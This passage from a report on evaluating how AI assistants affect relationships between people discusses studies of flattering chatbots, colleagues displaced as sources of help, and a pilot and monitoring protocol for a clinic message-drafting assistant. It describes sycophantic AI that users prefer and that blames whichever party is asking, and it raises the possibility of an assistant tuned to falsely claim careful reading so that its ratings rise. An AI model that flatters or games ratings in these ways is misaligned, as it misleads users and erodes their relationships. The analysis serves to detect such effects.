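The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral advice. Suppose people's willingness to repair a quarrel would be 4.9 without advice, 4.8 after flattery and 5.3 after criticism. The difference between flattery and criticism would be 0.5 points, as in the live chat, but flattery would account for only 0.1 of it. Neutral advice is hard to write because people often read a neutral reply as mild approval.

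*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those with the flattering AI blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Blame and willingness to apologise are different outcomes, so this result does not contradict Cheng and colleagues. But it is now more plausible that part of the effect they found came from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

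A lower willingness to apologise isn't always harmful. Someone whose colleague bullies them, for example, may do well to apologise less. Forum users had judged who was at fault in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had established this for the real ones.

### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. By the end, participants with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI.

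That is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the neutral AI would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations) and did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them.

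Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that after an AI understands people effortlessly, they judge others by a higher standard. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. After one conversation with the flattering AI, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 standard deviations). A user might therefore see a friend as often as before but stop bringing up problems, and measuring only the time they spend together would not detect this change.

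The three-week study is a good model for evaluators because it measured several outcomes at the start and end, checked others every week, and included people who dropped out in its analysis. But satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. The study also compared two kinds of AI, so it does not show that people who consult AI become less satisfied than people who don't. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do damage, so everyday use, much of it about recipes and spreadsheets, would probably have a smaller effect.

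User ratings would not reveal the problem. When 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. A company that chose between versions by user preference would tend to choose the flattering one.

### What users report

The interviews in *From Content to Strategy* give a more favourable picture. About half of the participants saw little or no effect on their relationships, and the rest saw benefits. One blind participant's parents had refused to let him attend his grandfather's funeral, and he believed they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him, and he became more willing to talk to them. A charitable guess like this may help even if it is wrong, but the AI could not have known the parents' reasons, and only they could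 confirm them.

Some participants turned to AI because their friends always took their side. For them, the realistic alternative to an AI's advice is advice from a loyal friend, which may be just as one-sided. But their impression that the AI was neutral is weak evidence that it was, because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described flattering models as objective or fair.

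The interviews and the experiments are compatible. Nobody would notice a drop of 0.19 points in their own satisfaction, so many people could truthfully report no effect even if there were a small average loss. All 26 participants were also volunteers aged 19 to 30, and people whose relationships had ended badly may have been less willing to discuss their use of AI.

Participants who found the advice helpful tended to use AI less over time, often because they had learned to handle similar situations themselves. Declining use can therefore indicate success, and frequent use is poor evidence that the advice works.

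### Asking the other party

One interviewee had also been the other party, when her mother consulted an AI about how to talk to her. When she found out, the effort moved her almost to tears. Other people are less pleased. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, analysed 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication, including 62 accounts by users and 26 by partners on the receiving end. They call the arrangement a "covert triad", because the AI interprets the partner and suggests what to say while only one of the couple knows about it.

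These accounts cannot show how common harm is, because the researchers found them by searching for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me". Such searches tend to find posts about discoveries and disputes, and partners who never find out don't post about it. An evaluator who wants a fair sample has to recruit both people before either consults the assistant.

An evaluator could recruit pairs of people who have an unresolved disagreement and randomly assign one person in each pair, the user, to discuss it with the assistant, discuss it with a neutral version, or write about it alone. A week later, the evaluator asks the other person whether the user has apologised or tried to put things right, and how well the user seems to understand their side. The user also writes a short summary of the other person's position, and that person rates its accuracy. If users who talked to the assistant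 consider themselves more understanding but their summaries are no more accurate, the assistant has probably improved only their opinion of themselves.

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the share who apologise were 75% in one group and 50% in another, as in the letters, about 55 pairs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% with the same chance would take about 385 pairs per group. The evaluator should not show either person what the other told the assistant or the researchers, because that could start a new quarrel.

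A cheaper test needs no new participants. The evaluator collects 100 disputes for which both people have written an account, and gives the two accounts to the assistant in separate conversations. If, in 60 of the disputes, the assistant tells each person that the other is at fault, its verdict in those disputes depends on who is asking. This test measures the advice, not its effect on anyone, so it is best used to screen an assistant before a trial with real pairs.

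### Asking colleagues for help

AI can displace conversations between people even when its answers are correct. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that 74% of regular AI users now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. Some students do the same with questions for their teachers. Such reports rely on people's memory of how often they used to ask each other.

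*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in an experiment with 248 American office workers. Each participant read ten short scenarios about preparing a presentation due the same day, and the worker used AI in all but two of them. After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would value a particular colleague's feedback on the task, seek it and use it. The average of the three ratings was the score for intended help-seeking.

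Across 2,444 evaluations, this score was 0.24 points lower when the scenario included AI (95% confidence interval from about −0.31 to −0.17). That is roughly the drop that would result if one participant in four answered one point lower on all three questions. A second score, for how comfortable participants would be working with the colleague on the task, was 0.25 points lower.

The fall was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by getting feedback on a draft (0.26), seeking reassurance (0.17) and looking up information (0.12). Some participants thought that AI would give them better ideas than their co-workers would. The falls for reassurance and information were not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The fall for reassurance was significant before the correction, so the experiment doesn't show that AI leaves requests for reassurance unaffected.

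Whether the AI helped with the task or did it outright made no significant difference, nor did its access to company documents. Intended help-seeking was 0.31 points higher when colleagues could see the conversation with the AI than when the conversation was private. Since the average loss was 0.24 points, this implies a loss of about 0.09 with visible AI use and 0.39 with private use. Participants explained that the colleague would already know the background and could see that they had tried to solve the problem themselves. But a colleague who has to search a long AI conversation for the question may resent the extra work, as recipients of workslop do.

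"Social erosion" is too strong a term for these results. The scenarios described colleagues who already had good professional relationships, and nothing in the experiment could change those relationships. The questions about comfort concerned a single task. All participants used AI at work at least a few times a week, and the researchers excluded people who distrusted it, so the results may not apply to reluctant users. Each participant also saw scenarios with and without AI, with the differences highlighted, and could have guessed what the researchers expected.

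### From intentions to behaviour

People's intention to ask for help can weaken without reducing the number of requests they make. Someone who was almost certain to ask may become slightly less certain and still ask, and someone who never asks cannot ask less often. The number of requests falls only if enough people were already close to deciding not to ask.

People may also take on more work when they have AI. Suppose an employee used to handle 20 tasks a month and asked a colleague about 25% of them, or 5 tasks. With AI, the employee handles 25 tasks and asks about 20% of them, which is still 5. The employee is less likely to ask about any given task, but the colleague hears from them as often as before.

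Evidence about actual behaviour is mixed. In the experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, some participants reported turning to other people after giving up ChatGPT, which suggests that the AI had been replacing some contact. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of Chinese service employees in which those who worked more with AI sought less help. They also cite research in which frequent AI users were lonelier but gave their colleagues more help, perhaps because they missed company.

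An evaluator can test whether the ratings predict requests for help by collecting the same ratings from employees and then counting their requests over the next month. If employees who give lower ratings ask for help at least as often as others, the ratings are a poor substitute for counting requests. To find out whether AI causes a change, the evaluator should also randomise which teams get the assistant.

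### Teams with less trust

In October 2026, the *Harvard Business Review* published a survey of more than 1,000 desk workers by Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues. Werdmuller's *AI can weaken relationships between people* (2026) summarises the main result as a drop of at least 20% in trust and coordination when people ask AI instead of a colleague. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), apparently citing the same survey, reports that 20% of respondents habitually went to AI before their colleagues, and 49% said teammates came to them less often because those teammates asked AI first. Respondents could know that people asked them less, but they often had to guess why.

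The word "drop" suggests that AI use lowered trust. But low trust could also lead to AI use (reverse causation), because people who don't trust their colleagues have a good reason to ask a machine. The invented table below shows how reverse causation could produce the whole result. Half of its 100 employees are in helpful teams, where trust averages 80 out of 100, and half are in unhelpful teams, where it averages 55. In this example, AI has no effect on anyone's trust.

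| | Ask AI first | Ask colleagues first |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in helpful teams | 10 | 40 |
| Employees in unhelpful teams | 40 | 10 |
| Average trust | 60 | 75 |

Trust is 20% lower among people who ask AI first, but only because most of them have unhelpful colleagues. The effect could also run in both directions, since distrust may lead people to use AI, which gives them fewer chances to discover that a colleague is helpful.

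Repeated measurement can help separate the explanations. If trust falls only after people start asking AI more, that supports displacement, and if AI use rises after trust has fallen, that supports reverse causation. The evaluator should compare each employee's answers with their own earlier ones, because some people are more trusting than others. Even then, a reorganisation could lower trust and increase AI use, and only random assignment would rule out that explanation.

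### Counting contact

Contact diaries record conversations that leave no written trace. At the end of each day, employees list whom they asked for help, who asked them, and what it was about. Five days of entries before employees get the assistant and five more three months later may be enough, since people get careless with long diaries. The evaluator can check the diaries by counting how often both people report the same conversation. Keeping a diary may itself remind people to talk to each other, so the comparison group must keep one too.

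Message counts are easier to collect and cover everyone, but they miss face-to-face conversations. Totals can also mislead. In an MIT experiment summarised by the United Nations University (UNU), human-AI teams sent 137% more messages than all-human teams but 23% fewer social ones. An evaluator should exclude messages to and from the AI, count social messages separately, and record how many different colleagues each person contacts.

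A network survey gives each employee a list of the team and asks whom they went to for help in the past month. In a team of eight, each person could name seven others, so there are 56 possible links. If the number of links falls from 28 to 21, the team has lost a quarter of them. It also matters which links were lost. The losses may be spread across the team, or all seven people may have stopped asking the same colleague, who is now isolated. The survey needs names, so outside researchers should hold the answers.

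When AI displaces a colleague as a source of help, that colleague is the absent party. SmarterArticles quotes a manager at a building materials company who said, "No one really asks me anything anymore", and wondered what the point of his job was. An evaluator who asked only his staff might have heard that they were getting faster answers and had no complaints. Evaluators should therefore ask everyone how often others seek their help and whether they would like that to change.

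### When the remaining conversations look better

Many evaluations ask people to rate a conversation just after it ends, so they leave out conversations that never took place. The invented figures below show one employee's conversations with a manager in a month, which the employee rated from 0 to 10.

| | Before the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions, each rated 6 | 12 | 2 |
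| Discussions of plans or problems, each rated 8 | 8 | 7 |
| All conversations | 20 | 9 |
| Average rating | 6.8 | 7.6 |

The average rating rises from 6.8 to 7.6, although no conversation has improved. The assistant now handles most of the routine questions, which had the lowest ratings, and the employee has also lost one of the more valuable discussions. A company that looked only at the ratings would report a better relationship even though the number of conversations had fallen by more than half.

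Selection can also make an assistant look harmful. If employees take easy questions to the AI and bring their managers only mistakes and complaints, the average rating of conversations with managers may fall even though each kind of conversation goes as well as before. Comparing ratings within each kind of conversation would reveal this, though the routine questions employees still ask a manager may be harder than the ones they now ask the AI.

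It is safer to survey people on fixed dates, whether or not they have talked to each other recently. The survey then includes employees who had no conversation with their manager that month, who may have lost the most. The evaluator should report the number of conversations of each kind next to the ratings.

### When less contact is welcome

Losing some conversations does no harm. Research that Chow and colleagues cite describes "collaborative overload", in which constant requests for help exhaust the people who receive them. Downes (2026), in *AI can weaken relationships between people*, responds to the team survey by suggesting, partly in jest, that colleagues should try being better colleagues. He recalls that when a manager proposed that a colleague help him with some coding, the response was "Just use Claude."

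Employees often have practical reasons for asking AI. HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes a survey of 1,068 Australian employees in which 57% named speed as a reason, and 42% of respondents still went to a manager or colleague first. One participant in *From Content to Strategy* said that asking people for help embarrassed him and made him feel he owed them a favour. If AI spares him that and his colleagues are glad of the extra time, fewer requests benefit everyone concerned.

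The evaluator can check this by asking both the employees who used to go to colleagues with questions and the colleagues who answered them. Less contact is probably harmless if both groups are content, employees still report mistakes and conflicts to each other, and nobody has lost their only regular contact. If only those who used to ask questions are content, the problem is like that of the manager at the building materials company, whose employer could address it by giving him other ways to share what he knows.

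Evaluators should study new employees separately, because newcomers may need to ask small questions to get to know anyone at all. Someone who has worked with a colleague for ten years can stop asking them where the forms are and still trust them with a serious problem. An evaluator could follow people who join teams with and without the assistant, then ask them after six months how many colleagues they would tell about a serious mistake.

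## Adding relationship measures to a deployment evaluation

A deployment evaluation consists of the tests and monitoring that inform a decision to release an AI system, keep it, change it or withdraw it. Most of these evaluations cover accuracy, security and the user's satisfaction, and they could also cover the other party to the relationship. Some harms take months to appear. For example, a company may learn that its newcomers no longer confide in their colleagues only after it has bought the assistant and built habits around it. An evaluator can find other harms before anyone signs a contract.

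### Who can test what

The developer can try several versions of an assistant and change the one that does harm, but usually can't reach its customers' patients, students or employees. A hospital, school or employer can question both people in a relationship, but it receives a finished product and can change only the settings, the user training, the wording of the disclosure and who uses the assistant.

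Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) divide the work similarly in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They give AI developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities and consider the companies that build applications best placed to test effects on people. They see governments and other outsiders as often best placed to study effects on society. For relationships, the hospital or employer has to do more than this division implies, because a vendor cannot survey patients it has no contact with.

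| Stage | Who runs it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with paired volunteers | Developer | Whether one version harms relationships more than another |
| Limited pilot | Hospital, school or employer | The effect on real relationships over a few months |
| Release decision | The same organisation, with patients, students or employees taking part | Whether the results meet limits set in advance |
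| Monitoring | The same organisation, with notice of updates from the developer | Slow changes, and changes caused by updates |

For the paired tests, the developer recruits pairs of people who already know each other, such as managers and employees from many companies. One person in each pair writes to the other, either alone or with one of two versions of the assistant, and the recipient rates how much they feel the writer paid attention to them. With about 175 pairs per group, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two versions. Volunteers have less at stake than employees whose company has bought the software, so a good result justifies a pilot but not a general release.

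A hospital should ask for these results before it signs a contract. The contract should require the developer to announce every model change, because an update could make the earlier results irrelevant.

### Comparing two versions before release

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) showed that such a comparison is feasible. In the main experiment, 557 Americans in 60 sessions discussed a divisive political topic in small text chats. Each session had four three-minute rounds, and after each round participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

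The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of three conditions. In the first, participants had no AI. In the second, GPT-4o suggested messages that argued firmly for the participant's own opinion ("individual assistance"). In the third, it also took account of the other members' opinions and looked for common ground ("relational assistance"). The researchers then measured segregation, the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group. A value of 1 would mean that people talked only to those who agreed with them, and a value of 0 would mean that opinions made no difference to who talked to whom.

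| | Individual assistance | Relational assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that AI wrote | 45.1% | 37.0% |
| Largest increase in the number of messages | 37.9% | 20.0% |
| Change in segregation per round, relative to no AI (95% confidence interval) | −0.010 (−0.049 to 0.029) | −0.056 (−0.095 to −0.017) |

Only relational assistance clearly reduced segregation. That alone doesn't prove that the two versions differ, but a rough comparison based on the published intervals suggests they probably do. The estimated difference is 0.046 per round, with an interval from about 0.007 to 0.085.

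A developer who chose between these versions based on usage would have picked the wrong one. Participants sent more messages with individual assistance and accepted more of its suggestions, but groups with different opinions drifted apart faster than without AI.

In May 2026, Huq and colleagues added 154 participants who read the relational advice as a written instruction but got no suggested messages. Their messages became slightly more positive, but segregation did not fall. A company may therefore not get the same benefit by sending its managers a page of tips. However, these participants took part nine months after the others and were not randomly assigned alongside them.

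The participants were anonymous strangers who talked for 12 minutes and could walk away from people they disliked. An employee cannot walk away from a manager, and people can stay in a group without trusting its members. The individual version was also unusually combative because the researchers told the model to reinforce people's opinions even if this was divisive. The experiment shows that an assistant's instructions can change how people treat each other, but not that ordinary assistants push them apart.

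A developer could adapt the design to a manager's messages by comparing a version of the assistant that uses only what the manager wants to say with one that also uses the employee's last message. The second version processes more information about the employee, who never agreed to use the assistant, and Huq and colleagues list consent and privacy among the problems that relational assistance raises.

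### Why simulated people cannot replace the other party

Recruiting pairs is slow, so a developer may want to have a language model play the patient or the employee. Researchers have proposed simulated participants for social science, but Weidinger and colleagues judged in 2023 that the methods were too immature to support responsible decisions. Models have improved greatly since then, but the main difficulty remains that a simulated patient has no history with the doctor and nothing to hide. The actors who played psychiatric patients in Dubai had the same limitation, even though they met the doctor in person.

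Simulations can also give a false sense of precision. If 80% of 10,000 simulated patients approve of a reply, the margin of error is less than one percentage point, but that margin covers only how much the result would vary if the simulation were run again. If 72% of real patients would approve, a million more simulated answers would not bring the estimate closer to 72%. The error could easily favour the assistant because, as Weidinger and colleagues warn, using models from one family to evaluate each other can amplify their common blind spots.

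Simulated people are still useful for early testing. A developer can run thousands of simulated exchanges to find drafts that ignore a question or offer condolences to the wrong person, and correct them before a volunteer sees them. An evaluator could also record a model's predictions before a pilot and compare them with what patients say. If the predictions were good for several assistants, the evaluator could use the model to decide which versions to test first, but would still need to test with patients because the next assistant may cause a problem that none of the earlier ones did.

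### What current frameworks measure

Weidinger and colleagues propose evaluating AI systems in three layers. The first is capability, such as whether a model produces false statements. The second is human interaction, which includes unintended effects on people who use the system or are "exposed to AI outputs". This layer can therefore include the other party in a relationship, such as a patient who reads an AI-drafted reply. But the "dyad" they describe here is a person and an AI system, not two people. The third layer is the effect on larger systems, such as a hospital or the economy. Most of the evaluations they surveyed, which were published up to October 2023, belonged to the first layer.

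They found the same emphasis in the tests that developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published with large new models. Developers now usually publish such tests in a system card, which accompanies a model's release. Three-year-old findings can't show what the latest cards contain, so a hospital should search the current card for any result from someone who did not operate the model. A sycophancy test does not qualify, because it scores the advice and not its effect on the person it is about. Even a card with such a result would describe the general model, while the hospital is buying a product with its own instructions and screens.

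The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how AI applications affect people in realistic use through its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Testers planned meals, planned trips and asked about television series without wanting spoilers. NIST (2025) defines a session as one tester using one application. Testers answer questionnaires about whether they found the information accurate and whether they trust the application.

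The pilot therefore did not measure effects on anyone else. One of its prepared questions about travel mentions a friend in a wheelchair, but the design does not collect answers from friends. NIST has said that ARIA may expand to broader effects, such as those on the workforce. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a newer NIST programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety.

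NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* comes closer. It lists "any effect on the dynamics and quality of patient-clinician interactions" among the risks that organisations may need to reduce. It also tells them to monitor whether any groups of patients hesitate to seek care because they object to scribes, and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These are the right concerns, but the performance measures it names are accuracy, reliability and uptime, so an organisation could follow the guidance without learning whether its patients felt listened to.

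NHS England has promised guidance on evaluation and monitoring for 2026 and 2027. Meanwhile, its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that NHS organisations have been told to adopt scribes "at pace". It cites a study in which scribes increased direct interaction with patients by 23.5% and shortened appointments by 8.2%. These figures are encouraging evidence about observed attention, but they don't show whether patients felt more attended to or disclosed more.

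The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists its seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. The relationship between patient and clinician is not one of them, although a hospital could include it in quality monitoring. The Joint Commission and CHAI call the guidance initial and high-level. According to the commentary *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), the guidance recommends monitoring for worsening performance, bias, and drift (gradual change in how a system behaves).

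The Joint Commission has since added a voluntary certification for responsible AI use, which its announcement, quoted by 24x7, calls a matter of trust as well as safety. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) lists what hospitals must demonstrate, including data management, bias reduction, safety evaluation and training. Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to earn the certificate, as Hughes (2026) reported in August in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*. Patients should not take the certificate as evidence that a hospital has checked how AI affects their relationship with their doctor.

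| Framework | Does it cover people other than the user? |
|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues' three layers | In principle, as people exposed to AI outputs |
| NIST's ARIA pilot | No |
| NHS England's guidance on scribes | Yes, as a risk to watch, but without a standard measure |
| Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance | Patients' safety and privacy, but not their relationship with clinicians as a separate element |

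None of the four provides a ready-made measure of trust, rapport or felt attention. Nuffield Trust's *Ambient voice technology in health care* observes that evaluations of scribes seldom measure patients' experience, and that those that do often invent their own questions. The lack of a ready-made measure may be one reason.

### A protocol for a message-drafting assistant

Suppose a large network of clinics wants an assistant that drafts doctors' replies to patients' messages. The developer has already tested it with paired volunteers, and 410 doctors agree to join a pilot. The evaluator randomly assigns 205 of them to use the assistant for four months, the longest pilot that NHS England allows for scribes. The others write their own replies. All figures below are invented.

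| Part of the protocol | What the network decides in advance |
|---|---|
| Main measure | The share of patients who answer "fully" or "mostly" when asked how far the doctor considered what they wrote; 80% before the pilot |
| Other measures | Trust in the doctor, anything the patient chose not to mention, and the number of messages and visits |
| Checks on conduct | Doctors open the patient's message before at least 99% of replies, and every AI-drafted reply carries an accurate note |
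| Margin | A fall of 4 percentage points in the main measure |
| Groups checked separately | Patients with a mental illness, parents writing about a child, and patients writing in a second language; a margin of 10 points for each |
| Stopping rule | Pause at once if a patient comes to harm because a doctor sent a draft unread; stop halfway if the main measure is more than 4.5 points lower with the assistant |

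Outside researchers send each patient the survey only once. With the method used earlier for the scribe, the network needs about 4,100 surveys per group, or 20 for each doctor. The evaluation also checks conduct because ratings alone would reward a doctor who hides careless use of the assistant.

Ursin and Salloch argue that scribes need different safeguards in emergency, psychiatric and children's care, and the same reasoning applies to messages. For example, a parent who writes about a teenager may be happy with a reply that the teenager finds intrusive, so the researchers should also question children who are old enough to answer.

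The separate margins are wider because the groups are smaller. If each group makes up a tenth of patients, the pilot will include about 410 surveys per group with the assistant and 410 without. That is enough to rule out a fall of 10 points, but ruling out a fall of 4 points would take more than five times as many doctors. A harmless assistant would also fail at least one of the three group checks about 18% of the time. If one group fails, the network should therefore stop using the assistant for that group's messages and collect more answers before rejecting the product.

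The halfway rule follows a convention from medical trials, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, under which researchers stop early only if the difference exceeds about three standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a chance difference, and halfway through this pilot, three of them equal 4.5 points. If the assistant really lowered the main measure by 8 points, the check would stop the pilot about 98% of the time. Checking the results every week and stopping at the first bad one would catch the harm sooner, but it would also stop many pilots of harmless assistants.

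The next table shows how the network would act on four possible results, provided that the conduct and group checks are satisfactory.

| Change with the assistant | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +1 point | −1.4 to +3.4 | Release |
| −1 point | −3.4 to +1.4 | Release, because the fall is smaller than 4 points |
| −2 points | −4.5 to +0.5 | Do not release yet; change the assistant or collect more surveys |
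| −7 points | −9.6 to −4.4 | Withdraw |

The third result is the hardest to act on. The assistant may well be harmless, but the network agreed beforehand to release it only if the pilot ruled out a fall of 4 points.

If the main measure passes but the records show that doctors opened only 85% of messages, the network should not release the assistant either. Patients may be satisfied only because they don't know that their doctors left some messages unopened.

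### Setting an alarm

Four months is too short for some effects, and assistants change after release. Suppose the network surveys one patient of each of 400 doctors every month, so that the answers are independent. If 80% of patients normally say that the doctor considered their message, the standard error of a month's result is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

An alarm set three standard errors below the baseline goes off when a monthly result falls below 74%. If nothing has changed, it will give a false alarm about once in several decades. Suppose the true share falls to 76%, the full 4-point loss that the pilot was designed to rule out. Monthly results will then vary around 76% with a standard error of 2.1 points, and about 17% of them will be below 74%. On average, the network would wait nearly six months for an alarm, and there is about a 32% chance that none would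 occur in the first six months.

If 10,000 patients write to their doctors every month, a 4-point fall means that 400 more of them each month feel their doctor barely considered their message. That could add up to more than 2,000 patients before the alarm goes off.

Moving the alarm threshold to 76% would catch the same fall in about half of all months, but it would also cause a false alarm every three or four years. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a closer look. A better method, called a cumulative sum chart, adds up small shortfalls. Each month, the evaluator subtracts the month's result from 78%, which is halfway between the baseline and the loss that matters, and adds the difference to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the evaluator resets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 5 points.

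For example, monthly results of 77%, 75% and 76% would bring the total to 1, then 4, then 6 points. The alarm would go off in the third month, although no result fell to the original threshold of 74%. On average, this method would detect a fall to 76% in about three months, and false alarms would be about as rare as with the original threshold.

Ratings can fall for reasons other than the assistant, such as a shortage of doctors, so an alarm doesn't show that the assistant is responsible. The network could keep a few randomly chosen doctors without the assistant as a comparison, but with only 100 surveys a month from their patients, the standard error of the difference would be 4.5 points. These surveys would be more useful for explaining an alarm, after several months of results, than for raising one. The network should also introduce each major update to a random half of the doctors first,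 which would provide a new comparison with little extra effort.

Surveys sent after a reply also miss patients who have stopped writing. The network should survey a random sample of all its registered patients twice a year to find the people NHS England worries about, who hesitate to seek care at all.

### Cost and privacy

If each completed survey costs $5, the pilot's 8,200 surveys would cost about $41,000, and monthly monitoring would add $24,000 a year. A large network can afford that, but a rural clinic with three doctors could not collect enough answers however much it spent. Small clinics would have to pool their results or rely on a trial elsewhere. The Nuffield Trust cautions that evidence from one scribe or setting may not apply to another, so even a pooled trial should include small clinics. Clinics could pool their results if they asked the same questions, and NHS England could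 include some shared questions in the evaluation guidance it is preparing.

The effort should also match the risk. A tool that corrects spelling in appointment reminders hardly needs a pilot with 410 doctors, but a tool that writes to patients about test results does, particularly if the clinics expect to use it for every message.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because the evaluation collects information from people who never chose the assistant. To check groups separately, the evaluator must know who has a mental illness. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that collecting sensitive traits can put people at risk and that some communities may experience an evaluation as surveillance. The evaluator can reduce these problems by letting patients state their own group or decline, counting messages without reading them, and using the same protections that employees need when they rate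 a manager.

Patients who agree to the use of an assistant in their care have not necessarily agreed to be studied. In England, clinicians do not need explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's own care, though they must be open about it, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). An evaluator who wants to analyse recordings for research should ask for consent separately. Some patients will refuse, and the evaluator should accept less complete results rather than study people against their will.

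### Scores that become targets

Once a rating decides whether a product can be sold, people will look for ways to raise it. A developer could train the assistant to begin every reply with "I've read your message carefully", which might raise the rating by several points even if the doctor had read nothing. A clinic that paid bonuses for high ratings would give doctors a reason to ask patients for them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target.

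The measures are still useful, but an evaluator should account for this problem when using them. The pilot's check that doctors open messages is harder to satisfy with pleasant wording, although a doctor can open a message without reading it. The evaluator could also ask a few questions that the developer has not seen and change them every year. If the published ratings rise while the answers to the unseen questions stay the same, the assistant has probably become better at passing the test. Monitoring results should not affect an individual doctor's pay. They would also be a poor guide to it, because there are so few surveys per doctor.

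### Efficiency and acceptable loss

Some managers will argue that a small loss of rapport is worth accepting if doctors save an hour a day. They may be right, because a patient who waits three weeks for a reply is poorly served even if the reply is warm. But it may be possible to save time without losing rapport. In the NHS study, direct interaction increased while appointments became shorter. It also matters who gets the time saved. Emergency departments in the same study saw 13.4% more patients per shift, which helps people in the waiting room but may leave less time to talk with each patient.

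Combining time and rapport in one score would be a mistake. If every ten minutes saved counted as much as one point of felt attention, saving an hour would cancel out a loss of 6 points, which is more than the protocol allows. With a separate margin for rapport, managers can weigh the time saved against a small loss, but they can't accept a loss beyond the margin, however much time is saved.

Patients, including some who refuse to let AI handle their messages, should help set the margin before the pilot starts. Weidinger and colleagues stress that evaluation always involves a decision about what to value, and here the developer profits from a release and the clinic saves money, but patients bear the loss. Patients need the choice in concrete terms, for example whether replies that arrive a day sooner would be worth 4 more patients in every 100 feeling that the doctor had barely considered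 what they wrote.

A panel of a dozen patients cannot represent every patient, and its members may disagree. The network remains responsible for the decision, so it should publish the margin and the reasons for it before anyone sees a result. If patients with a mental illness would accept a smaller loss than other patients, the network can either set a stricter margin for them and pay for the extra surveys this requires, or leave their messages to the doctors.
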